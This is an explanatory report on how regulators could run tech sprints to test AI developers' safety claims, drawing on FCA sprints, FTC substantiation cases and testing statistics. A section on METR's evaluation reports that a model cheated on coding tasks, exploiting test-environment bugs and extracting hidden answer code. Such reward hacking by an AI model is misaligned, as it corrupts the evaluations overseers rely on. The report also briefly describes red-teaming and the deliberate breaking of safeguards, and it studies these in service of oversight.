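# Regulator-run tech sprints for testing claims about AI safety

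## What a regulator's tech sprint is, and what it could test

A tech sprint is a short event in which a regulator brings outside teams together to build prototype tools for a stated problem. Financial regulators developed the format for problems such as money laundering and banks' data reporting. A regulator could also use a sprint to test claims about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers, the companies that build these models, often publish such claims in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and protections. The outside teams could build tools that check whether evidence supports the claims.

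A safety claim here is a developer's statement about what its system will not or cannot do, what the system is protected against, or how the company manages risk. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, for example, or add filters that screen what users type and what the model produces.

No regulator appears to have run a tech sprint specifically on AI developers' safety claims. The nearest precedent is a 2023 sprint on greenwashing (making false or inflated environmental claims) held under the Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group that supports innovation in finance. Public contests to break AI models and governments' own tests of those models are also relevant, but all these precedents offer only indirect evidence about a sprint on safety claims.

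### From hackathons to the first TechSprint

The tech sprint descends from the hackathon, an event where programmers, designers and subject specialists work together intensively for a few days on a piece of software. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, set up a small team to look at "regtech", technology for meeting regulatory requirements and supervising compliance. According to the FCA's *Fostering innovation through collaboration* (2020), the regulator wanted to use its power to bring firms together, but round tables and conferences seemed a poor fit. Staff had seen hackathons work well elsewhere and decided to try one on a regulatory problem.

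The FCA held its first TechSprint in April 2016. Forty people from ten organisations spent two days on consumers' access to financial services. Daryl Wilkinson, whose firm helped to run the event, said KPMG, Visa Europe, Lloyds Banking Group and the Post Office were among those present. He believed that no regulator had held such an event before, and the FCA also describes itself as the first. Both were involved in the event and so have an interest in the claim, but nobody seems to have disputed it.

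By July 2019 the FCA had held seven sprints, the largest with around 200 active participants from 80 organisations. Most lasted two to five days, but one in November 2017 lasted two weeks. About 40 people worked as a single group, with no competing teams or prizes, on translating a reporting rule into a form that a computer could execute, so that software could pull the required data directly from a firm. Many of them were still developing the project more than two years later. The FCA's current page, *TechSprints*, distinguishes these events from PolicySprints, at which participants discuss policy and build nothing. The FCA scheduled its latest TechSprint, on synthetic data for detecting money laundering, to run for eight weeks from 13 May to 8 July 2026, with an opening bootcamp, a development phase and a final showcase.

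A sprint usually produces a proof of concept, a working demonstration that an idea can succeed. The FCA takes part in the discussion but does not endorse the results. Under its working principles, industry leads each initiative, and that part of the precedent fits AI safety claims less well. Banks had their own reasons to want cheaper reporting and better detection of crime. A developer whose published statements are being tested has less reason to help, and some reason to steer the teams towards a test that its own model will pass. A regulator that copied the FCA's format would have to reconsider who leads.

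### Building a tool and attacking a model

People use "hackathon" for two activities that a regulator needs to keep apart. At a tech sprint, teams build a tool, such as software that reads a system card and lists every safety claim for which the card reports no test. In an open contest, many outsiders work under common rules to make an AI system fail or to show what it can do. Much of this is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A regulator can use the tool from a sprint on one developer after another, while a contest produces findings about the specific model versions that contestants attacked.

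The best-known early contest took place at DEF CON, an annual convention of computer hackers. In May 2023 the Biden administration announced that major developers would open their models to public evaluation there. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop held before the event, lists Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI among them. A later event, GRT2, had stricter requirements. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes a format in which participants had to prepare statistically valid reports on a flaw, not just a single embarrassing answer from a model, and the companies reviewed the reports and responded.

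GRT2 also shows how the two activities can support each other. Its participants used Inspect, a free model-testing software framework that the UK's AI Security Institute had already built. Someone has to build such a tool before a crowd can use it, and building tools is the part of the work that suits a sprint.

Time is another reason to keep them apart. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives some durations for evaluations at AISI, a government body that tests the most advanced models and was then called the AI Safety Institute. Its lightest tier, which is fully automated, takes a few days to run and one to two weeks once staff have checked and written up the results. The deepest tier, with expert red-teaming and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks. AISI called these tiers an ideal it was still working towards, and they assume a standing team with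 its tests already written. A two-day event that tried to judge a model from scratch would fall short of even the lightest tier, though two days may be enough to build a rough tool.

### The hackathon in the US AI Action Plan

The US government has proposed an event that sounds very like a tech sprint on AI safety. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, lists more than 90 recommended federal actions. The plan recommends that the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) coordinate a hackathon with academic partners. CAISI is the government's main contact point with industry for testing AI models. The hackathon's stated purpose is to have talented people from American universities "test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security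 vulnerabilities". *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reproduces the passage.

The passage describes an open contest. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise describes it as a way to crowdsource the search for vulnerabilities, and stresses that the plan's main items are only proposals. The passage doesn't call for participants to compare their findings with the developer's claims. The organisers could easily add that step, but without it the event would produce a list of flaws without showing whether any company had misdescribed its product.

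Searches up to October 2026 found no report that the agencies have held the hackathon. In a March 2026 presentation on its work under the plan, NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, did not list it. The only "hack-a-thons" it mentioned were training activities for its own staff. This is weak evidence that the hackathon has not happened, since the White House named four other federal bodies besides CAISI, any of which could have taken the lead. The agencies could also have held a small or unpublicised event.

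Two other programmes are easy to mistake for it. NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have announced AI Forge, a research and development programme in collaboration with CAISI, which appears to address another recommendation in the same part of the plan. The Presidential AI Challenge is a competition in which school pupils and teachers build projects with AI, and it does not test developers' models.

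### Regulators and testing institutes

Who convenes a sprint determines what can happen afterwards, because a regulator has legal powers over the firms in its field. The FCA's rules, for example, require UK financial firms to send it data. A regulator with comparable powers over AI developers could demand the evidence behind a safety claim and act against a company that had none. The FCA's remit is finance, so its sprints offer a method but no authority over AI developers. Whether any body has that authority, and which one, depends on each country's law.

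A testing institute works by agreement with developers. AISI describes itself as a constructive partner to developers and tests some models before release in cooperation with the companies. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, describes CAISI's work with companies as voluntary, and *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. On 3 August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, Reuters reported that the US administration had settled the details of new tests of models' hacking ability, which would also be voluntary. According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), the official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report the results.

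An institute can learn a lot this way, often more than a regulator could through a formal demand, because companies hand over unreleased models and experts know how to test them. But a company can decline, and an unfavourable result carries no penalty in itself. AISI also thought the science was too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe. It would be sensible for the regulator to convene the sprint and take responsibility for any follow-up, while an institute lends the technical staff and test software. None of the precedents combines these two roles for AI safety claims.

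### Why outside checks are wanted

A developer chooses the tests for its own model, runs them and decides which results to publish. It also earns more if the results look good. Even an honest team that believes in its product may stop looking for problems a little early, or choose a test it knows how to pass.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how the practice has gone in other industries. It adds that readers of public documents usually cannot tell the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more widely, or whether the company softened or left out bad findings. Giving assessors confidential material only partly solves the problem, because they work under individually negotiated contracts and the developer can substantially influence when the assessment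 happens, what it covers and what becomes public. The paper proposes a profession of independent auditors, and several of its authors have an interest in that remedy because they work for organisations whose business or mission is assessing AI models. But AISI describes the problem similarly, and says one advantage of an independent tester is that it has no conflict of interest in choosing which risks to examine.

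Publishing more information would not solve this either. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details of their security confidential, and that only experts can interpret much of the rest. A sprint could help with the shortage of expertise by turning some expert judgement into software that a regulator's staff can run, but it cannot produce information that the company has withheld.

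### Four kinds of safety claim

How far a sprint could get depends on the claim. Consider four invented statements about one imaginary model:

- "The model refuses to help users write malicious software." This is a claim about what a model will not do.
- "The model cannot break into a company's network unaided." This is a claim about what it cannot do.
- "Our filter stops 99 per cent of attempts to get round the refusals." This is a claim about how well a safeguard works.
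- "No new model goes into use inside the company before a safety review." This is a claim about what the company does internally.

The statement about refusals is the easiest to check from outside. A team could build a tool that phrases the forbidden request in thousands of ways, sends each version to the model and grades the replies. AISI already uses language models to grade answers to its own test questions. The models follow marking guides that specialists write, and AISI calibrates their grades against human scores. One clear case of compliance would refute the statement as worded, while a long run of refusals would support it only for requests similar to those the team tried.

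Inability is much harder to establish, because a model can fail at a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. The tester may have worded the task badly or given the model no suitable software. The model may also have refused, which can hide an ability that a determined user would find. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability on a task. AISI's methods include better instructions, extra training, access to tools and deliberately breaking safeguards, but it conceded that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it had reached the limit of what a model can do. Edwards reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, which lets evaluators test ability with less interference from refusals. Sprint teams with only the public product would struggle to tell whether a model was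 unable to do a task or was refusing to do it.

The filter's 99 per cent figure depends on whose attempts were counted. A developer can reach it against a fixed list of old attacks and still have a filter that a patient attacker defeats in an afternoon. NIST reported that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models hold up against attackers who adapt. CAISI addressed this with an automated red-teaming system that keeps varying its attacks, retains the ones that work best, and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. That effort is a more useful measure than a bare percentage, and a sprint could ask teams to build a similar system for the particular safeguard a developer describes.

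Testers need minutes, access logs and the memories of staff to establish whether the safety review took place, because questioning the model cannot settle it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see governance records and conduct interviews. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, which outsiders cannot test. A sprint could produce software that compares a written policy with dated records and flags each release that has no matching review. Its users would need the records, and a regulator's legal powers would help more than programming skill in obtaining them. Without the records, a team can check only whether the company's published statements agree with one another.

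## Turning a safety claim into a test

Developers write safety claims for customers, journalists and policymakers, and even a numerical claim can leave out most of what a tester needs to know. For example, a developer might claim that its model fails on fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests. Before a sprint team could build a test for this claim, someone would have to decide which version of the model it covers, which requests count as harmful, what counts as a failure and how many requests to try. A regulator should make these decisions in writing before anyone sees a result.

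No regulator appears to have published a procedure for doing this with AI safety claims. A workable one can borrow from advertising law, from the practice of organisations that test models and from ordinary sampling statistics. It has five steps:

1. Quote the claim exactly, with its date and the place where the developer published it.
2. Name the model version, the safeguards, the users and the setting that the claim covers.
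3. State what would count as a failure.
4. Fix the scoring rule and the pass mark.
5. Decide how much evidence would be enough.

An exact quotation matters because a paraphrase can change the test. Rewording the invented claim as "The model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests" would change it, because a model that answers a request for malicious software with a useless program has not refused, but arguably has not failed either. Web pages also change, so the regulator needs a dated copy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, included captures of a company's web pages from October 2023 and April 2024 in its complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a case about a tool for detecting AI-written text.

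The scope of the claim also needs to be defined carefully. A developer may sell the same model as a chat app that filters inputs and outputs, and as a service with fewer filters that other companies build into their software. The claim may be true of the app but false of the service. Some developers also set looser limits for vetted security researchers than for the public. The scope also covers the setting, including the language, the length of the conversation and whether the model can browse the web or run code. A result holds only for the combination of version, user and setting that the testers tried, which may differ from the system the developer released.

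Defining a failure is often the hardest step. A model might give half of a dangerous set of instructions, a complete set with a mistake that makes it unusable, or facts that anyone could find in a school textbook. Reasonable people will disagree about whether each of these counts as a failure. The regulator can settle this by writing example replies that count as failures and others that don't, then having two people grade the same batch separately to see how often they agree. If they often disagree, the definition needs revising.

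The scoring rule covers everything else that could change the count: who grades the replies, what happens to a run that crashes, and whether ten attempts at one request count as one trial or ten. The pass mark is the most failures the model may have in the whole test. The amount of evidence needed depends partly on statistics and partly on the law.

### The FTC's reasonable-basis rule

In its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reaffirmed that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Evidence that meets this standard is called substantiation. The FTC reasons that anyone who makes an objective claim implies they have grounds for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A company without a reasonable basis therefore breaks the law even if its claim later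 turns out to be true.

How much evidence the company needs depends partly on how it words the claim. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have the tests. Otherwise the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. For a claim that a model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, most of these factors favor requiring a lot of evidence. A false claim could have terrible consequences, and sending a model several thousand test requests costs little compared with building it. Expert opinion is a less certain guide, since model testers still disagree about what counts as good evidence.

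The FTC also holds safety claims to a stricter standard. Its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about a product's safety features. A trained refusal might well count as a safety feature, but the notice addresses products in general, and its application to AI safeguards is unsettled.

Tests from a sprint would nearly always come after the claim, and the FTC does not accept later evidence as a substitute for evidence the company should have had when it made the claim. The agency may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order to seek. If the charge is that the claim is false, the date of the evidence doesn't matter. A regulator can therefore test the model to find out whether the claim is true, but it needs the developer's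 records from the time to determine whether the developer had good grounds for making it.

Part of the FTC's experience counts against using a public event for the investigation itself. The agency used to send many firms in an industry the same demand for evidence and publicize it. It concluded that these "rounds" were costly and had little or no enforcement benefit over individual requests, and it switched to non-public demands to particular companies. A sprint could still supply tools for investigators to use afterwards.

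### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI program had written a text. The company claimed on its website that the tool could do this "with 98.3% accuracy" for text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other programs, and that it had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

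According to the FTC's complaint, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They designed it to recognise machine-written academic text and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from the other AI programs that Workado named.

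The students had also published their test results, and Workado took its 98.3 per cent figure from their tests on academic text. It ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted. On a mixture of human and AI-written text from outside academia, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 per cent. The model caught 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts in that category.

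These figures measure different things. On an even mixture, a detector that recognised 96 per cent of the human texts and 53.2 per cent of the AI texts would have an overall accuracy of about 74.5 per cent. The FTC blurred this distinction in its April 2025 announcement by giving 53 per cent as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. Workado's claim fails by either measure, but in a closer case the choice of measure could decide the outcome. A regulator should therefore specify its measure as carefully as it expects a developer to.

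Workado took a real result and applied it to texts and AI programs that the test had not covered. A developer could make the same mistake with a safety claim, for example by measuring the refusal rate on single questions in English and then advertising that rate for a product that holds long conversations in fifty languages. Naming the setting is meant to catch this kind of error.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. Commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none, as the FTC announced in August 2025. The order forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes them. It must also keep the records behind that evidence, and the FTC's list of them would serve almost unchanged as a request to an AI developer:

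- the test protocols, any changes to them, and the reasons for choosing the methods and measures;
- the test data, where they came from and what they contained;
- how the company processed the test data, and how this differed from its processing of the training data;
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test;
- the reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected use;
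- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results.

For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts the claim or calls it into question. A regulator could usefully ask an AI developer for the same.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC agreed that independent testing can help to substantiate a claim, but declined because it thought the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes an earlier version of the order that would have let outsiders see some of the evidence, by requiring Workado to post a statement of it on the product's web page. The final order contains no such provision. Workado must have evidence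 and show it to the FTC on request, but it may do all the testing itself.

### Evolv's scanners and IntelliVision's "zero bias"

Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered scanners that screen people for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner had reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, which led to what the FTC called "a 50% false alarm rate". This could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of the scans set off false alarms.

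Evolv could have cited a sensitive setting as evidence that its scanner found weapons and a less sensitive one as evidence that it let laptops through, but its customers needed both at once. Ferguson (2024) stressed this conflict in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. AI safeguards have the same problem, because a developer can make a filter stop nearly every harmful request by letting it block many harmless ones. A regulator should therefore ask for both error rates at the setting customers use.

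The FTC also objected to Evolv advertising a test report as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's account of the complaint, Evolv had helped that organisation design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. When a developer cites an outside evaluation, the regulator should ask who designed the test, who paid for it and who could edit the report.

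IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, claimed that its product had "zero gender or racial bias". It also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The agency also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that a photograph or video could not fool the system. The FTC finalized its order against the company in January 2025.

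The software made errors at different rates for men and women and for different racial groups, but equal error rates are only one possible meaning of "unbiased". In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson declined to choose a definition. He argued that IntelliVision could have specified what it meant but did not, so it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation.

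### Claims that are too vague to test

Ferguson's argument gives developers a good reason to make precise safety claims, because a vague claim could leave them with several things to prove. It also suggests that a regulator might prepare for a sprint by asking for any details missing from a claim and recording the answers. The claims in this table are invented.

| Claim | What is missing | What the regulator can ask |
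|---|---|---|
| "Our model is safe." | The harm, the users and any limit | Which harms do you mean, for which users, and how often may they occur? |
| "Our safeguards are robust." | The attacker and the effort | Which attacks did you try, for how long, and how many succeeded? |
| "The model adds minimal risk of biological misuse." | A scale and a comparison | Minimal compared with what, and which result would have changed your view? |
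| "We test extensively before release." | The tests and their consequences | Which tests did you run, on which version, and which results would delay a release? |

A sprint team should not try to test statements such as "We care deeply about safety," which will remain untestable whatever the regulator asks. That sentence contains no objective assertion, and the FTC's substantiation rule covers only objective assertions.

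A developer may answer these questions with a much narrower claim than the one it published. It might explain that "robust" referred to a fixed list of 500 known attacks. The team can then test the narrower claim, but the regulator should keep the published claim in mind, since customers read that one and may have taken it to mean much more.

### How far the law reaches AI developers

The Workado, Evolv and IntelliVision precedents all concern how well a product worked, and none concerns what a developer of advanced general-purpose models said about their dangers. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, directly addresses such statements by developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. It prohibits them from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", according to *California Enacts AI Frontier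 Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the prohibition also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk and whether it complies with its own published safety framework. The Act exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The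 rule could therefore cover a false statement that a model cannot help to make a nerve agent, but normally not one about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

Because of the good-faith exemption, a failed test would not prove a violation. The state would also need to know what the developer knew when it made the statement, which may be hard to find out. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions. The group wanted stronger federal rules and so had reason to stress this weakness, but the weakness is real. A tool that compared developers' statements with test results could give the Attorney General firmer evidence.

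One reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises a different worry, that the rule encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. The Act limits this by requiring large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and any role outside evaluators played. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a system card containing this information is enough. Developers can still word these assessments carefully and vaguely.

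The FTC may soon apply its own rules to the same companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency gave no further details. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the subpoenas cover safeguards and marketing materials, citing an unnamed source quoted by Axios. Those records would let investigators compare what the companies promised with what they had in place, but the subpoenas don't establish that either company broke the law.

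In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, after deciding that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order burdened innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first action under an instruction in America's AI Action Plan to review all its final orders. The reversal is probably weak evidence of how the FTC now treats substantiation, because the agency objected to condemning a product merely for its potential misuse. It also finalised the Workado order a month after the White House published the plan.

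### Why the scoring rule comes first

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, showed how much can depend on a scoring rule when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

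METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then had to decide what such a run was worth, and it calculated the time horizon in three ways:

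| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs, so anyone free to choose the rule for counting cheating afterwards could choose the result. Suppose the developer had claimed that the model completes fewer than half of software tasks that would take a person 50 hours. METR's standard rule would support the claim, since even the top of the interval is below 50 hours. Counting the cheating as success would contradict the claim, and discarding those runs would leave it undecided.

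The right scoring rule depends on the claim. If a developer makes a claim about how well its model solves programming problems, a stolen answer should count as a failure. If the developer claims that the model cannot break out of a restricted computer system, an exploit against the test environment may demonstrate that very ability, and scoring it as a failure would hide the evidence.

METR had a standard rule but still considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions. A regulator's plan should therefore allow for an "inconclusive" result and state in advance what would trigger it, such as cheating in more than a certain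 share of runs.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the regulator has defined all the terms in the claim that the model fails on fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests. It draws test requests at random from a large pool that represents the requests the claim covers. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the model would have a 99 per cent chance of passing each test and a 0.99^*n* chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row. That chance first drops below 5 per cent at 299 tests.

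If a model passes all 299 tests, the result supports the claim that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the claim is true, which would also depend on what the regulator knew about the model beforehand.

If the plan allows one failure, the regulator has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

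0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n*−1)

This total first drops below 5 per cent at 473 tests. If the plan allows two failures, the number rises to 628.

The regulator must choose one of these plans before it starts. If it can respond to a single failure in 299 tests by carrying on to 473 in the hope of seeing no more, a model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from just under 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. Testers can use statistical methods that allow for checking results along the way, but they have to build these into the plan.

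Small tests also make good models more likely to fail. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent comfortably satisfies the claim but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. The other 78 per cent of the time, the test would wrongly flag a sound claim as unsupported (a false positive). A model that fails only once in 1,000 requests has a 74 per cent chance of passing under the 299-test plan and a 92 per cent chance under the 473-test plan, which allows one failure. A regulator that intends to act against developers who fail should pay for the larger test, or a much larger one.

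All these numbers rest on assumptions that real tests can easily break:

- The tests must be independent. If a team writes one request and rewords it 299 times, the model may treat every version alike, and the team has learned little more than it would from a single test.
- The requests must be a random sample of those the claim covers. Contestants in an open contest choose their attacks in order to win, so the formula does not apply to their success rate.
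- The grading must be accurate. If the grader misses one failure in five, the regulator needs 373 clean tests instead of 299.
- The system must stay the same throughout. A developer that updates its filter halfway through has replaced the product under test.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. If one request in twenty concerns biological weapons, a model that fails on 20 per cent of those and no others has an overall failure rate of only 1 per cent. A regulator that cares about a particular harm has to test for it separately. Ten categories with 299 tests each would need 2,990 tests, and a good model would have ten chances to fail by bad luck.

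Even a well-supported failure rate of 1 per cent may be falsely reassuring. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are seldom independent. A model that recognises a dangerous request may refuse every version of it, while a user who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner. The regulator should therefore ask whether the developer's figure is the chance that a single request succeeds or the chance that a persistent user eventually does. For a user to have only a 1 per cent chance of success over 100 independent attempts, the model could fail on only about one request in 10,000. Supporting that claim at 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 30,000 tests with no failures.

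## Designing and running the sprint

Once a regulator has decided what would count as a failed claim, it needs someone to build the test. A sprint can do this, but it takes months to organise and occupies skilled people for days or weeks, so the FCA wants a compelling business case before committing to one.

### When a sprint is the right tool

The FCA starts by asking whether technology could solve the problem. For safety claims, software could help check documents or query a model, but it could not help obtain a company's internal records.

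The problem should also be too big for one organisation to solve. The FCA reserves sprints for such problems, for example how banks can lawfully share data to catch criminals. Checking AI safety claims in general probably qualifies, because regulators in many countries face the same task and few have all the skills for it. Doubts about a single company's claim would not qualify, because an investigator can pursue them by writing to the company.

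The FCA then considers who will keep working on the prototypes after the event. It looks for organisations with a commercial incentive, such as a bank that would save money or a software firm that would gain a product to sell. A tool for checking safety claims might have only a handful of regulators as customers, so the regulator that runs the sprint should set aside staff and money for further development before it invites participants.

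Even then, another method may be better. If some developers make vague claims because nobody has told them what evidence a regulator expects, guidance would help more than software. Participants at the FCA's AI Sprint, an event about AI in financial services, asked for such guidance. The trade publication A-Team Insight reported that they wanted the FCA to specify minimum measures of fairness, explainability and robustness, and to share example documents that firms could reuse in audits.

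A regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, would suit a developer that wants help with its evidence before it publishes a claim. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that sandboxes take a lot of resources and directly help only the firms that take part. Participation is voluntary, and she expects confidentiality concerns to deter some companies. A sandbox would also give the regulator no tool to use on developers that stayed away.

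Commissioned research is a better choice than a sprint when the work needs one expert team for several months or involves confidential material that the regulator could not show to dozens of outsiders. If good tools already exist, the regulator can hold a technology showcase day where their makers demonstrate them.

### The problem statement and use cases

A problem statement tells teams what to solve. Several recent sprints have involved AI, but none of their problem statements concerns developers' claims about their own models. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a worldwide body of financial regulators, asked teams to help small investors avoid AI-enabled scams and learn about finance with AI, with final demonstrations set for 8 October in Madrid (IOSCO, 2026). The Alliance for Innovative Regulation, a US non-profit that runs sprints with regulators, lists about two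 dozen events. The closest to testing such claims is a July 2024 sprint in which the US Federal Housing Finance Agency looked for uses of generative AI in housing finance and for controls to go with them.

A sprint on safety claims would need a new problem statement, such as "How can a regulator's staff find out within a week whether a developer's evidence supports a particular safety claim?" This question specifies the user, the deadline and the decision the tool should support. A broader question, such as "How can technology make AI safer?", would attract more entries, but the organisers would have no way to compare them.

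The organisers then break the problem into use cases, which are specific situations for the tools to handle. The FCA writes some of these as stories about people. For a 2017 sprint on money and mental health, it described Steven, a man with bipolar disorder who took out several online loans during a manic episode. Other use cases are technical questions, such as how banks could search for suspicious patterns across their separate databases without breaking privacy law.

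Both forms would work for safety claims. The story might be about an official with legal training and no programming experience who has five working days to check a 200-page system card. A technical use case might be using software to detect that a developer had tested a different version of its model from the one on sale.

The organisers also have to decide whether to prescribe a technology. In 2019 the FCA limited a sprint on financial crime to methods for analysing data without revealing it. This attracted leading specialists, but they guarded their ideas, asked for more privacy at the venue and signed non-disclosure agreements with their teammates. The FCA saw more competition and less collaboration than usual, and concluded that neither open nor restricted use cases are better in general. Leaving the technology open would be wise for safety claims, since nobody has yet shown which kind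 of tool works best.

### Data for the teams

The FCA draws up a table for every sprint that matches each use case to the data that teams will need for it. A sprint on safety claims could add a column for how the organisers know the right answer, as in this invented example:

| Use case | Data for the teams | How the organisers know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match each claim in a system card to a test | Real system cards and invented ones | Experts have marked the claims that have no matching test |
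| Check a claim that a model refuses certain requests | A pool of requests and a small model | The organisers trained the model to comply with some of the requests |
| Compare a safety policy with company records | Invented policies and dated logs | The organisers left some required reviews out of the logs |

The FCA uses real data only if they are already public and contain no personal information. Published system cards would usually qualify, but internal records would not. For sensitive subjects, the FCA has used synthetic data, which imitate the patterns in real records without describing real people. Preparing synthetic data takes statistical skill and a good understanding of the behaviour being imitated.

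According to the FCA, teams in its 2026 sprint on money laundering would test detection methods on synthetic transactions that it supplied, and would also assess how well such data help people to develop and check their tools. The FCA does not appear to have published the results. Anyone who generates the transactions can record which ones represent laundering, whereas real bank records contain crimes that nobody has noticed. Synthetic data would have the same advantage in tests of safety claims.

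The FCA also learned to pay for its most important datasets. Data companies will sometimes prepare them for free, but their staff then fit the work around other duties, which makes delays and mistakes more likely. Another reason to pay in a sprint on safety claims is that the developers themselves hold the most relevant data.

### Recruiting people and forming teams

The FCA does not pay participants or cover their travel and accommodation. It believes they come because they are interested in the problem, want to meet people in the field, and can present their work to senior executives and investors. Unpaid work favours people whose employers will give them the time. A sprint on safety claims could therefore attract many staff from large technology companies and few from universities or consumer groups, so the regulator should consider covering expenses for those who need help.

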